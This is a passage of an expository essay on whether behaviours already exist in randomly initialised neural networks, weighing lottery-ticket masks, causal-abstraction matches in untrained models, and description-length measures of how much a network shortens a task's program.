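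To play chess with the waterfall, we would have to translate a chess position into an initial state of the water, wait, and translate the final state back into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the translation would have to solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program with access to a waterfall, there is an equally good program without one that needs about as much time and memory.

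Complexity theorists have already had to rule out translations that solve the problem themselves. They call a problem complete for a class if it is among the hardest in the class, meaning that a method for solving it, combined with a program that translates between problems, would solve all the others. The class P consists of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. If the translating program were allowed that much time too, it could solve the other problem unaided, and every problem in P would count as complete. Complexity theorists therefore restrict the translating program, typically to a very small memory. Aaronson draws the general lesson that two computations are equivalent in an interesting sense only if the translation between them is too weak to solve either problem on its own.

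### Why a mask is better than Putnam's mapping

The subnetwork that a mask selects really does compute the target. Putnam draws up his mapping after the rock's seven minutes are over, using knowledge of what the rock did. An engineer fixes the mask before the inputs arrive, and the subnetwork must then give nearly the right output on every permitted input, including those that nobody ever tries. It therefore meets Chalmers's demand about what would happen in other circumstances. It also has separate parts that do separate jobs, because the construction in the proofs copies the target layer by layer, with identifiable connections standing in for each of the target's weights.

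This makes the triviality problem worse for pre-existence claims, because a stricter definition of computing a function won't make them informative again. Chalmers could avoid triviality with a stricter definition because rocks and walls fail to meet it, but the subnetworks do meet it, as do all 3,628,800 versions of the digit reader.

(There is also a difference in the other direction. Putnam leaves the rock as it is, whereas a mask alters the network. One could insist that only the altered network computes the target, which was Wentworth's complaint about masks in the first place.)

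Aaronson's test gives a more useful result. Running a masked network requires no translation of the image or the answer, so no computation is hidden in that step. The work happens earlier, when somebody chooses the mask. If they choose it by trying masks on thousands of labelled digits, the search had enough information to produce digit reading without help from this particular network, and it might have done equally well with another random one. A pre-existence claim should therefore be judged by how much easier this network makes it to obtain the behaviour, compared with a different network or none. We could measure that help in bits or computing time. The theorem gives no reason to expect special help from one network, because nearly every other seed would also work.

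### Algorithms in untrained language models

The same problem has recently come up in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. One popular method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network uses a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Because the algorithm's variables may not correspond to single neurons, the researchers first transform the internal state with a reversible function, called an alignment map, then swap some of the resulting numbers and transform everything back. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

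Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs that task. The main conditions are that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since it assumes that the network already performs the task, but the paper's experiments do.

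One task uses a sentence that introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gives something to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm stores the order of the names in a single internal variable, which it uses to pick the answer. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The match with the algorithm was perfect for untrained models of every size, even though these models can't do the task at all. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of objects, the match was over 80% for a small untrained network.

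These maps are rather like the translation in Aaronson's waterfall. They are neural networks trained on examples of the task, so they may have done much of the computation themselves. The score was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't occurred in training. The subnetworks in the lottery ticket theorem don't have this weakness, because they must work on all permitted inputs.

Allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, does not fully solve the problem, because these can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B, a trained language model, keeps track of carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. A nearly minimal kind of linear map found two directions in the model's internal state that seemed to do this, and swaps along them changed the answer by ten, as predicted. But deleting both directions only lowered the model's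 accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. One direction distinguishes sums that need a carry from those that don't, and the other can push the answer up or down by ten. The map connected these two directions, which the model itself apparently does not do. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, as language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. With a similar map, another model seemed to contain a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

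In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map reveals, because the map lets someone control the network's output in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such truth explains much. We usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. This seems the right attitude to subnetworks too. We can accept that the digit reader is present, and then ask what that lets us predict.

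The Pythia experiments also suggest a better measure, which is how complicated the alignment map has to be. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the name task at around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, even before the first step, so the existence of a matching map doesn't distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. Maps with one or two layers matched it this well only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, so the trained model needs a less complicated map than the untrained one.

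### Grades of potentiality

Aristotle noticed that things can be potentially present in more than one way. In Book IX of the *Metaphysics*, a statue of Hermes is potentially in a block of wood, but earth is not yet potentially a statue because it must first turn into bronze. *On the Soul* distinguishes two senses in which a person can be a potential knower. Every human being is one because humans are able to learn. Someone who has learned grammar but isn't thinking about it is one in a stronger sense. Philosophers often illustrate this with an infant and a silent adult who knows Greek. Both can speak Greek, but the infant needs years of exposure to it first, while the adult only has to start talking.

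A trained digit reader waiting for its next image is like the silent adult, while a random network is at best like the infant, since something must change it before it reads any digits. It is able to read them only in the sense that an infant born in Athens is able to speak Persian.

Two grades are not enough. A student halfway through a Greek course is somewhere between the infant and the adult, and some infants may learn faster than others. Networks also vary. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets can't do their task before training but learn it unusually quickly, and Bebchuk and Shavit's masked toy network was already fairly accurate before any retraining. If potential comes in degrees, we can ask how long the instructions have to be, how much training it takes, or how likely the behaviour is to arise by chance. These quantities can differ between a behaviour and its rivals even when all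 of them are small enough to be present.

A measure of presence has to compare a behaviour with suitable alternatives. Before training, the ten output neurons of a random network are interchangeable. Any measure that treats them alike will, on average over many random networks, give the correct digit reader the same value as a version that groups the images in the same way but swaps the digit names. So the correct names are no more present in advance than any other assignment of names. It may still be easier to turn a random network into a function that groups digits by shape than into one that groups them arbitrarily, and a measure could quantify the difference.

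## How many bits the mask contains

In Wentworth's imagined network, the mask is the target circuit's weights written in binary. A mask for an ordinary random network doesn't resemble those weights, but it is about as long. Its length is therefore a natural first measure of how present a behaviour is.

A mask has one bit for each of the network's n weights, so a random network has 2ⁿ masks and at most 2ⁿ different subnetworks. Suppose a class contains N targets that differ so much from one another that no subnetwork is a good copy of two of them. A random network that contains a good copy of every target needs at least N masks, so n must be at least log₂ N. Picking one target from a list of N also takes log₂ N bits, so the mask can't be shorter than the number we would need if we listed the targets and used no network.

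### A lower bound from counting

Pensia and colleagues apply this argument to linear maps, which multiply a list of d inputs by a d × d matrix. As in their main theorem, the matrix must never make a vector longer. If the outputs of two matrices differ by more than 2ε on some input of length at most 1, no subnetwork can be within ε of both, because two errors of at most ε can't add up to more than 2ε.

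To count the distinguishable matrices, we start a list with one matrix and keep adding any that is distinguishable from all those already listed. When no more will fit, every permitted matrix is within 2ε of one on the list. A matrix has d² entries, so it is a point in a space of d² dimensions. The permitted matrices form a ball of radius 1 in that space, and the balls of radius 2ε around the listed matrices cover it completely. Each small ball has only (2ε)^{d²} times the volume of the large one, so the list has at least (1/2ε)^{d²} entries. Taking logarithms gives

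n ≥ d² log₂(1/2ε).

Pensia and colleagues require only that each target has at least an even chance of being in the random network, which lowers the bound by one bit. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 56,400 weights, whatever the distribution of the random weights. A network with two layers of weights therefore needs at least about 280 hidden neurons.

The same counting argument applies to nearly every target in the class. There are fewer than 2ᵇ bit strings shorter than b bits, so however we compress the masks, fewer than one target in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N.

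The masks in the proof of the theorem are not much longer than this if we count only the entries that depend on the target. The earlier random network, with 20 layers of 10,000 neurons, contains every ten-layer target 190 neurons wide, on an optimistic estimate. Its mask has two billion entries, or more than 5,000 for each of the target's 361,000 weights. Most of these entries only disconnect unused neurons or sort the paths into groups, and they can be the same for every target. About 19 million entries depend on the target, which is 53 per target weight. This is about what we should expect, because the proof requires each weight to be accurate to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, which takes 26 bits, and the mask has to copy each weight twice, once for positive inputs and once for negative ones.

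### Sparse masks

Many searches produce masks that keep only a small share of the weights. These masks are mostly zeros, so they are easy to compress. If a mask keeps a fraction p of n weights, there are about 2 to the power nH(p) masks it could be, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy. Specifying the mask then takes about nH(p) bits. H is 1 when p is one half, 0.88 when p is 0.3, 0.47 when p is 0.1 and 0.08 when p is 0.01.

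A small subnetwork can take many bits to specify, because the mask has to distinguish it from every other subnetwork of the same size, and a larger network contains more of them. Picking out one million weights takes 2 million bits in a network of two million weights, 4.7 million bits in a network of ten million, and 8.1 million bits in a network of a hundred million.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) found the untrained subnetwork that matched ResNet-34 on ImageNet, and the smaller experiments in their paper, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, fit this picture. On CIFAR-10, their subnetworks were most accurate when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and they note that the number of possible masks is greatest when half the weights are kept. When they widened the random network but held the number of kept weights fixed, accuracy rose. This is less surprising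 in terms of bits, because a wider network has a longer mask.

Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, prove that sparse masks can't get round the counting bound. They consider linear maps that lengthen a vector by a factor of at most √k, and a random network with n weights that may keep only k of them. If each map has at least an even chance of having a copy in the network, then

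nH(k/n) ≥ (d²/2) log₂(k/ε).

The left-hand side is the number of bits in the mask. A sparser mask lowers H, so n has to grow to compensate. By the earlier bound, a random network with twice the minimum number of weights has to keep at least 11% of them for most targets. With ten times the minimum, it could keep as few as 1.3%.

### Many masks for one function

The length of the mask also overcounts the bits needed when more than one mask works. In the eight-number example the mask has 8 bits, but three of the 256 possible masks give a sum within 0.01 of 0.30. Any of the three will do, so we only need enough bits to narrow 256 masks down to three. That takes log₂(256/3), or about 6.4 bits.

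We can specify the target without any random numbers by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 100 intervals of width 0.02 and giving the number of the interval that contains it. This takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is 0.2 bits more than we needed with the eight random numbers.

Subset sums greatly reduce the number of random draws we need, but they don't reduce the number of bits. The obvious method in the earlier section, drawing numbers until one lands close enough, takes 100 draws on average. The mask then has about 100 entries, only one of which is a 1, and giving its position takes about 6.6 bits. We could also do without a mask and draw a single number from each of several seeds until one is close to 0.30. This would take about 100 seeds, and identifying the one that worked again takes about 6.6 bits.

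The correction matters more in larger networks. *Quantization vs Pruning* uses a known result about sums of n random whole numbers of size up to M. When n is below log₂ M, there is almost never a subset that sums exactly to a given target. Above that threshold, the number of such subsets grows exponentially with n. If M is 1,000 and the target is in the middle of the possible sums, the formula gives about 320 such subsets out of 1,048,576 for 20 numbers, so the corrected count is 11.7 bits instead of 20. For 40 numbers, there are about 240 million such subsets, and the corrected count is 12.2 bits instead of 40. By comparison, specifying a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 directly takes 11 bits.

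So the raw length of a mask grows with the random network even when the target stays the same, while the corrected length hardly changes. The corrected length is the better measure. It is also much harder to obtain for a real network, because nobody can count all the masks that work. (The share that work is the probability that a mask drawn at random would work.)

### A digit reader and an image classifier

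The mask in Pensia and colleagues' copy of a trained MNIST network has 3,725,871 raw bits, one for each random number, or about 9.4 for each of the target's 397,000 weights. At their own figure of about 21 random numbers per weight, it would have 8.3 million. The total is probably lower because they fitted the range of the random numbers to the target, which they remark lets them use fewer numbers. The fitted range also contains information about the target, but it adds very few bits.

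At the usual 32 bits per weight, the target would take up 12.7 million bits, more than three times as many as the mask. But the copy only had to be accurate to within 0.01. If the target's weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to that accuracy takes 6.6 bits each, or 2.6 million bits in all, which is fewer than the mask contains. Some of the mask's extra bits made the copy more accurate than it had to be, since the solver looked for the best subset for every weight and most of the errors were well below 0.01.

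Ramanujan and colleagues found a more impressive mask in a random Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights. The mask keeps 30% of the weights, and the remaining subnetwork classifies 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Everything else in the network stayed at its starting value, including the first and last layers and the normalisation settings, so the mask contains everything the search learned. The mask's length is 69 million × H(0.3), or about 61 million bits (7.6 megabytes).

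| Description | Millions of bits | Compared with the mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34 at 32 bits per weight | 698 | 11.5 times as long |
| ResNet-34 at 16 bits | 349 | 5.7 times |
| ResNet-34 at 8 bits | 174 | 2.9 times |
| ResNet-34 at 4 bits | 87 | 1.4 times |
| Mask on the random Wide ResNet-50 | 61 | |
| ResNet-34 at 2 bits | 44 | 0.7 times |

The mask comes to 2.8 bits for each weight of ResNet-34. It is far smaller than the trained network at the usual 32 bits per weight, but mostly because networks don't need that many bits. It is only slightly smaller than a four-bit version. A two-bit version would be smaller than the mask but might well be less accurate. Ramanujan and colleagues didn't test ResNet-34 at low precision, so we can compare only the sizes.

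The number of bits in the mask also doesn't determine the accuracy. The 73.3% result depends on giving all the random weights in a layer the same size, with only their signs random. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, a mask of the same length reached only 68.0%. A random ResNet-101 with equal-sized weights reached 72.3% with a mask of about 38 million bits, so the last percentage point required another 23 million. Since the subnetwork only has to match ResNet-34's accuracy, a great many other masks would probably work too, and the corrected length could be well below 61 million bits.

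### Supermasks and compressed models

Zhou and colleagues introduced the name "supermask" for a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance. To make their first supermasks, they trained a copy of the network and chose a mask that kept only the weights that ended up large and had the same sign as at the start. Applying this mask to the original random weights gave 80% accuracy on MNIST. The 86% mentioned earlier came from also replacing every kept weight with a constant of the same sign. In both cases, the mask, a list of zeros and ones, was the only information the untrained network received from training.

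They then used gradient descent to choose the mask itself, with the random weights fixed. This gave 95.3% on MNIST. Using constant-sized weights and rescaling each layer according to the share of weights kept raised this to 98.0%, slightly above the 97.7% they got by training the weights in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10 the best supermask reached 76.5%, against 78.3% for ordinary training. (Rescaling bends the rule that kept weights stay unchanged, but it adds no bits, because anyone with the mask can work out the scale.)

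Zhou and colleagues noted in passing that supermasks can compress networks, since the seed and the mask are enough to rebuild one. Their MNIST network has 266,000 weights, so the mask has at most 266,000 bits, compared with 8.5 million for the same network at 32 bits per weight.

Engineers have since used masks to compress models and images. *Sparse Random Networks for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2022) has many devices train one model without sharing their data. The finished model is a seed and a mask, and takes less than one bit per weight. *LotteryCodec* (2025) compresses a single image by storing a mask over a seeded random network, along with some other learned values. The mask takes up to one bit per entry, whereas each rounded weight of a trained network typically takes more than 13. These figures are a little misleading as a measure of presence, because it usually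 takes several random weights to replace one trained weight. In the MNIST copy, one bit per random number came to 9.4 bits per target weight.

*Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) reports a much larger saving, up to 82 times fewer bits than sending a mask directly. Many masks will do, so each device works out a probability of keeping each weight and accepts any mask drawn from those probabilities. The server already has its own estimate of the probabilities, so the device only has to encode the difference between the two. The saving therefore applies to one update of a mask that the server already largely has. It may not extend to describing the finished mask to someone who has only the random network.

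### Targets with unusually short masks

One objection to the counting bound is that it concerns typical targets, and the behaviours that interest people are not typical. Few targets can have a mask much shorter than the bound, but recognising clothes or digits could be among those few.

*Double-Scoring* provides some figures for clothes. The experiments used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and an untrained network with about 334,000 weights. From the share of weights kept we can work out the length of each mask. These are the best results at four levels:

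| Weights kept | Bits in the mask | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18.7% | 232,000 | 82.7% |
| 13.4% | 190,000 | 82.1% |
| 10.0% | 157,000 | 78.0% |
| 5.0% | 96,000 | 71.9% |

Accuracy falls gradually as the mask gets shorter, so there is no single number of bits at which the network contains a clothes recogniser. A mask length therefore needs to be reported with its accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how good the search is. Another method that kept 5% of the weights reached only 60.6% with a mask of the same length. Better searches may find more accurate short masks, so the table gives upper limits on the number of bits needed for each accuracy.

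One way to judge whether these masks are unusually short is to compare them with masks that reproduce an arbitrary labelling of the training pictures. The search used 5,000 pictures, which can be sorted into ten classes in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways. By the counting argument, a mask that reproduces a typical one of these labellings needs at least 16,600 bits. All the masks in the table are far longer than that, so their length doesn't show that the correct labels are easier to reproduce than arbitrary ones. A 5,000-bit mask that got nearly all the training labels right would be remarkable by this standard. The masks' accuracy on new pictures is better evidence that they use real features of the clothes.

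If somebody found a short mask, it might be short because recognising clothes is a simple task for networks of this design, or because this particular random network happens to suit the task. Only the second explanation would support a claim about what this network contained before training. To tell them apart, we would repeat the search with other seeds. If the masks were equally short for every seed, the first explanation would be right.

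Luck is also very unlikely to save many bits. Suppose each mask has a one-in-a-billion chance of working, over the random draw of the weights, and we list 1,000 masks before the draw, so that ten bits are enough to name any of them. The chance that at least one works is at most one in a million. In general, the probability of saving s bits through luck is at most about 2⁻ˢ. Someone could beat these odds by trying a million seeds and reporting the best, but then the choice of seed contains about 20 bits of information about the target, which we have to add to the mask's bits.

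The limited evidence suggests that the choice of seed makes little difference. *Double-Scoring* ran each method on only three random networks. With the longest masks in the table, accuracy at recognising clothes varied by about 0.04 percentage points between networks.

Some methods use short strings from the start. In *Trading-off Accuracy and Communication Cost in Federated Learning* (2025), a string of n bits determines all m weights of a network, where n can be orders of magnitude smaller than m. Strings of this length can produce at most 2ⁿ networks, a tiny share of those with m weights. If such a method still finds accurate networks, the tasks it solves need far fewer bits than it takes to specify a typical network of that size, which supports the first explanation, that useful behaviours tend to be simple.

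For a simple target, though, even the best mask can be a longer description than necessary. Consider the linear map that copies each of 100 inputs to the matching output. The mask can delete all the unwanted connections by a fixed rule, but it still has to produce a weight of 1 a hundred times, each time from different random numbers. At 6.6 bits per weight, with separate copies for positive and negative inputs, that takes about 1,300 bits. This is much less than the 56,400 bits for a typical map of this size, but a short computer program could describe the same map in far fewer. Networks can also be specified without a mask. *Kilobyte Models* (2026), for example, stores trained networks as a seed and a few kilobytes of coordinates.

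## How much shorter the description becomes when the network is given

A mask is only one way to write instructions for turning a random network into a digit reader. A program could also rearrange the weights, train them on a few examples or ignore them, and the shortest such program may be much shorter than the best mask. To measure how much the network contributes, we subtract the length of this program from the length of the shortest program that produces a digit reader without the network.

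### Description length with and without the network

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) develops this measure for language models. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model gains almost all its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text, and that later training (post-training) only brings this knowledge to the surface. This is a pre-existence claim about a trained network, and researchers had debated it without agreeing on what "knowledge" meant.

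In their definition, a task T consists of a set of inputs, a probability for each input, a set of possible outputs, and a rule that scores each answer. If the task is to solve school maths problems, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The description length C(T) is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least some pass mark δ. The conditional description length C(T|θ) is the same, except that the program may read the network's weights θ free of charge. The information that the network holds about the task is

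I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ).

Suppose the shortest program that solves 90% of the problems takes a billion bits, and the shortest that does so with access to θ takes only 5,000. At that pass mark, having the network shortens the program by 999,995,000 bits.

The pass mark is needed because Kolmogorov complexity, the older measure of description length, is the length of the shortest program that prints a string exactly. Real networks make mistakes, and solving 90% of the problems may take far fewer bits than solving all of them, because the last few may be exceptions that the program has to list one by one. Raising the pass mark can never make the shortest program shorter.

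Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, because there is no general method for telling which short programs will eventually give an answer and which will run forever. Some untested program might reach the pass mark and be shorter than any found so far. The shortest program can't be longer than one already known to reach the pass mark, so the measured lengths are upper bounds, which a better search may lower.

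The length of the description also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task, because a program in one language can start with a translator for the other. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates this with LISP and Java. But a translator may take many thousands of bits, so a saving of a few hundred bits could appear or disappear when we change the language.

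Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose Python and let programs use any existing library without counting the library's code towards program length. They point out that someone could abuse this rule by moving a whole program into a library. In the extreme case, if the programming language included a trained language model, C(T) would already be small for many tasks, and supplying the same model again would not reduce it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) comes close to this, because it uses a language model to measure program length, and programs to which the model gives a high probability count as only a few bits. That may suit a test of intelligence, but to judge a pre-existence claim we need a language and libraries that contain nothing trained on the task.

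### A criterion for presence

We can now treat presence as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. A behaviour is present in a network to the extent that its description becomes shorter when the network is given.

Having the network never makes the description longer, because a program can ignore the weights. The saving is zero for the sculptor's block of marble, and it was about 0.2 bits for the eight random numbers we used to copy a weight of 0.30. For a network trained to read digits, the saving is nearly the whole description, because the program only has to run the network.

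Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same quantity to judge whether it is safe to publish a model's weights. If the weights only slightly shorten the description of how to perform a dangerous task, publishing them doesn't make the task much easier.

### Why a seeded network saves almost nothing

Suppose a computer generated θ from a seed. We take the shortest program that performs the task with θ, and put in front of it a short script that generates θ from the seed. The combined program no longer needs anyone to supply the network, so

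C(T) ≤ C(T|θ) + (length of the seed and script) + (a few bits to join the two).

Subtracting C(T|θ) from both sides shows that, for every task and every pass mark, the saving is at most about the length of the seed and script. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove the inequality for any network, using the shortest description of θ instead of the seed and script. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, proves a similar result for infinite sequences. In that setting, if a program can generate a sequence, the information the sequence contains about anything else is at most about the program's length in bits.

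If the libraries are not counted in the description, two lines of Python can set the seed and create the network. Those lines take sixty characters, or 480 bits at eight bits each, including the seed. An unusual architecture that no library contains might take a few thousand bits. The number of weights hardly affects the length, because the same two lines can generate a million weights or a trillion.

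Being given the random network shortens the description very little. In the random Wide ResNet-50 from the previous section, the mask for the subnetwork that correctly classifies 73.3% of ImageNet photographs takes about 61 million bits. Without the network, we also need the two lines of Python that generate its weights, which bring the total to roughly 61,000,500 bits. The subnetwork uses these weights when it runs, but they add almost nothing to its description. A random network also saves at most a few hundred bits on the digit reader or any of its mislabelling rivals.

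Most of those few hundred bits encode the script, which specifies the architecture and the distribution of the weights and is the same for every seed. Only the seed, usually 32 or 64 bits, distinguishes one network from another.

### Truly random weights

The seed bound does not help if the weights come from coin tosses. By the same counting argument as for masks, a list of a billion random weights almost certainly has no short description, so the inequality above would allow the description to become enormously shorter when the network is given.

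Such a saving is still extremely unlikely. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, Levin (2026) shows that neither computation nor random choices can be expected to increase the information that one object contains about another. This implies that random weights shorten the description of a given function by c bits with probability at most about 2⁻ᶜ. The previous section reached a similar bound for masks chosen in advance, but this one covers every possible program.

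For the proof, let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function f exactly, and K(f|θ) the length when the program may read θ. No program may be the beginning of another, so for any fixed θ, the sum of 2^(−K(f|θ)) over all functions f is at most 1.

Next we average each quantity over all random draws of θ, and call the result q(f). These averages also add up to at most 1. A computer that knows only how the weights are drawn can approximate them ever more closely from below, by simulating random networks and running programs on them. A standard theorem says that any q of this kind yields a program for f of about log₂(1/q(f)) bits, plus a constant a that doesn't depend on f:

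K(f) ≤ log₂(1/q(f)) + a.

Rearranging this shows that the average of 2^(K(f) − K(f|θ)) over all draws is at most 2ᵃ. The exponent is the number of bits saved. If more than a fraction 2^(a−c) of the draws saved c bits or more, the average would be larger than 2ᵃ. So

Pr(saving ≥ c) ≤ 2^(a−c).

Intuitively, a function can't be easy to describe with most random networks and hard to describe without one, because we could simulate random networks ourselves and see which functions they make easy to describe. The constant a is roughly the length of a program that specifies the architecture and the distribution, so it corresponds to the script in the seed bound. The network shortens the description by at least a + 30 bits in at most about one draw in a billion.

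The proof covers one exact function, but a huge number of functions may classify 90% of digits correctly. A random network might make any one of them easy to describe, and the small chances for each function could add up. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, shows that this rarely matters. If a random process has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of producing a member of a set, then some member has a description of roughly k bits. The exceptions are sets that contain a lot of information about which computer programs eventually stop, and Levin argues that nothing can generate such sets. The 2⁻ᶜ bound should therefore hold approximately for ordinary pass marks too.

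### The seed-swap test

These bounds lead to a practical test. Suppose the same script generates θ and θ′ from different seeds, and somebody finds a short program that performs a task with θ. A person who has only θ′ can write a program that first regenerates θ from its seed and then continues as before. So

C(T|θ′) ≤ C(T|θ) + (length of the seed and the call that uses it).

We can therefore compare seeds for any kind of program, as we did for masks, as long as each search uses the same method and effort. If the programs found for different seeds are equally short, θ contained no specific information about the behaviour, and any help it gave came from the architecture, the distribution or the search.

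A very large difference between seeds would not support the claim, because it would mean that one search had missed a shorter program. Suppose the best program found for one network were 10,000 bits shorter than the best one found for another. Regenerating the first network takes only a few hundred bits, so a program for the second network could do that and then run the shorter program. Only a difference of up to a few hundred bits could therefore come from the random draw, and the 2⁻ᶜ bound limits how large a difference to expect by chance.

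The test doesn't show how much the architecture contributes. For that, we have to change the architecture or remove the network altogether.

### Programs for adapting language models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs for three open language models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Some programs contain a few compressed training examples and train the model on them before answering. Others contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's layers. Others contain a compressed prompt with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. They use the model itself to compress the text, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits.

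They counted the bits in the Python script and in any file it used. After trying many settings, they kept the programs that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. The main tasks were GSM8K (school maths problems), English-to-French translation, and a test of following instructions such as "do not use commas".

Before adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. For translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Much of such a short program is overhead, since the script for a program that uses a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the maths program used a prompt, the prompt took only 654 bits.

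They also compared random, pre-trained and post-trained versions of the same models. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight Olmo3:

| | School maths | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score from random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Best score after pre-training | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Bits needed for the best pre-trained score | 5 million | 25 million |
| Bits beyond which length hardly matters after post-training | 10,000 | 10,000 |

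The 26.6% for random weights is less impressive than it looks, because a string of nonsense can also avoid commas. A program could do better than the 1.1% from random weights by ignoring them and containing a copy of the pre-trained weights, which would take about 112 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. The methods in the experiment had only the task's training data, which was not enough to replace pre-training on some 24 terabytes of text. The seed bound leads us to expect this result, since a program that starts from random weights has to supply almost everything itself.

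Post-training cut the number of bits needed for good performance by a factor of 500 for maths and 2,500 for instructions. This suggests that the pre-trained model could already perform well, but only with a program of 600 kilobytes or more. Whether a program of that size merely brings out existing knowledge depends on how many bits we call superficial, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold. The reductions may also be larger than post-training generally produces, because the post-training data included training examples for both tasks.

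### Probes on trained and random encoders

Researchers had used description length in a narrower way some years earlier. To test what a language model represents, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something like the part of speech of each word from the model's internal state. Probes also do surprisingly well on random networks, so high accuracy doesn't show that training the model put the information there.

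Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to a receiver who already has the network's internal states. In one of their two methods, the sender transmits a small first block of labels directly. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label takes one bit if the probe gives it probability one half, and three bits if the probe gives it probability one eighth. Both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until the receiver has every label. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the internal states, the probe learns it early and the total number of bits is small.

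A control task shows the advantage of measuring description length instead of accuracy. It gives every distinct word a random label, which the probe can only memorise. On the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random labels took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

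In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's upper layers with random ones. For part-of-speech labels, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length rose from 192,000 bits to 294,000. The network was only partly random, because the lowest layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, kept its trained weights. Describing the labels using that layer alone took 462,000 bits.

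The random layers therefore saved 168,000 bits. This saving can exceed the seed bound because the bound assumes that any program is allowed, whereas here the only program was a probe. A probe on the lowest layer receives each word in isolation, and the random layers mix in information about its neighbours. A less restricted program could have generated such layers itself. The saving therefore comes mainly from the architecture, and any other seed would probably have worked as well. This explanation fits the finding that the two random layers gave almost identical description lengths on every task, while the two trained layers differed.

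*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method, averaging the length over ten random shuffles of the data because the total depends on the order in which the labels are sent.

### Intrinsic dimension

Another early measure counts the numbers that training has to adjust. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, started from random weights θ₀ and allowed them to move only in d randomly chosen directions:

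θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that gradient descent can change. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which training z reaches a chosen threshold, which the paper sets at 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A threshold of 100% gave erratic results because tiny changes in accuracy could greatly change the measured dimension.

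A toy problem illustrates the idea. A list of 1,000 numbers is divided into ten groups of 100, and each group must add up to a given total. Because there are only ten conditions, some combination of almost any ten random directions gives a solution. The particular directions don't matter, so another random seed works equally well.

For handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions. Anyone can rebuild the trained network from two seeds, one for θ₀ and one for P, and 750 numbers, which take 24,000 bits at the usual precision. The length of this description is an upper bound on C(T) itself, because it includes the seeds. The best mask for digits had up to 266,000 bits, though it was also more accurate. Across 20 networks of this type, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

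Changing the architecture had a larger effect. A convolutional network, whose design suits images, needed only about 290 numbers, or 9,280 bits. This shortened the measured description by nearly 15,000 bits, although the new architecture takes far fewer bits than that to specify. The true C(T) was never more than the shorter figure, and the first network had given a looser upper bound. So when a random network seems to shorten the description by far more bits than its seed and script take up, it has probably made a short description easier to find.

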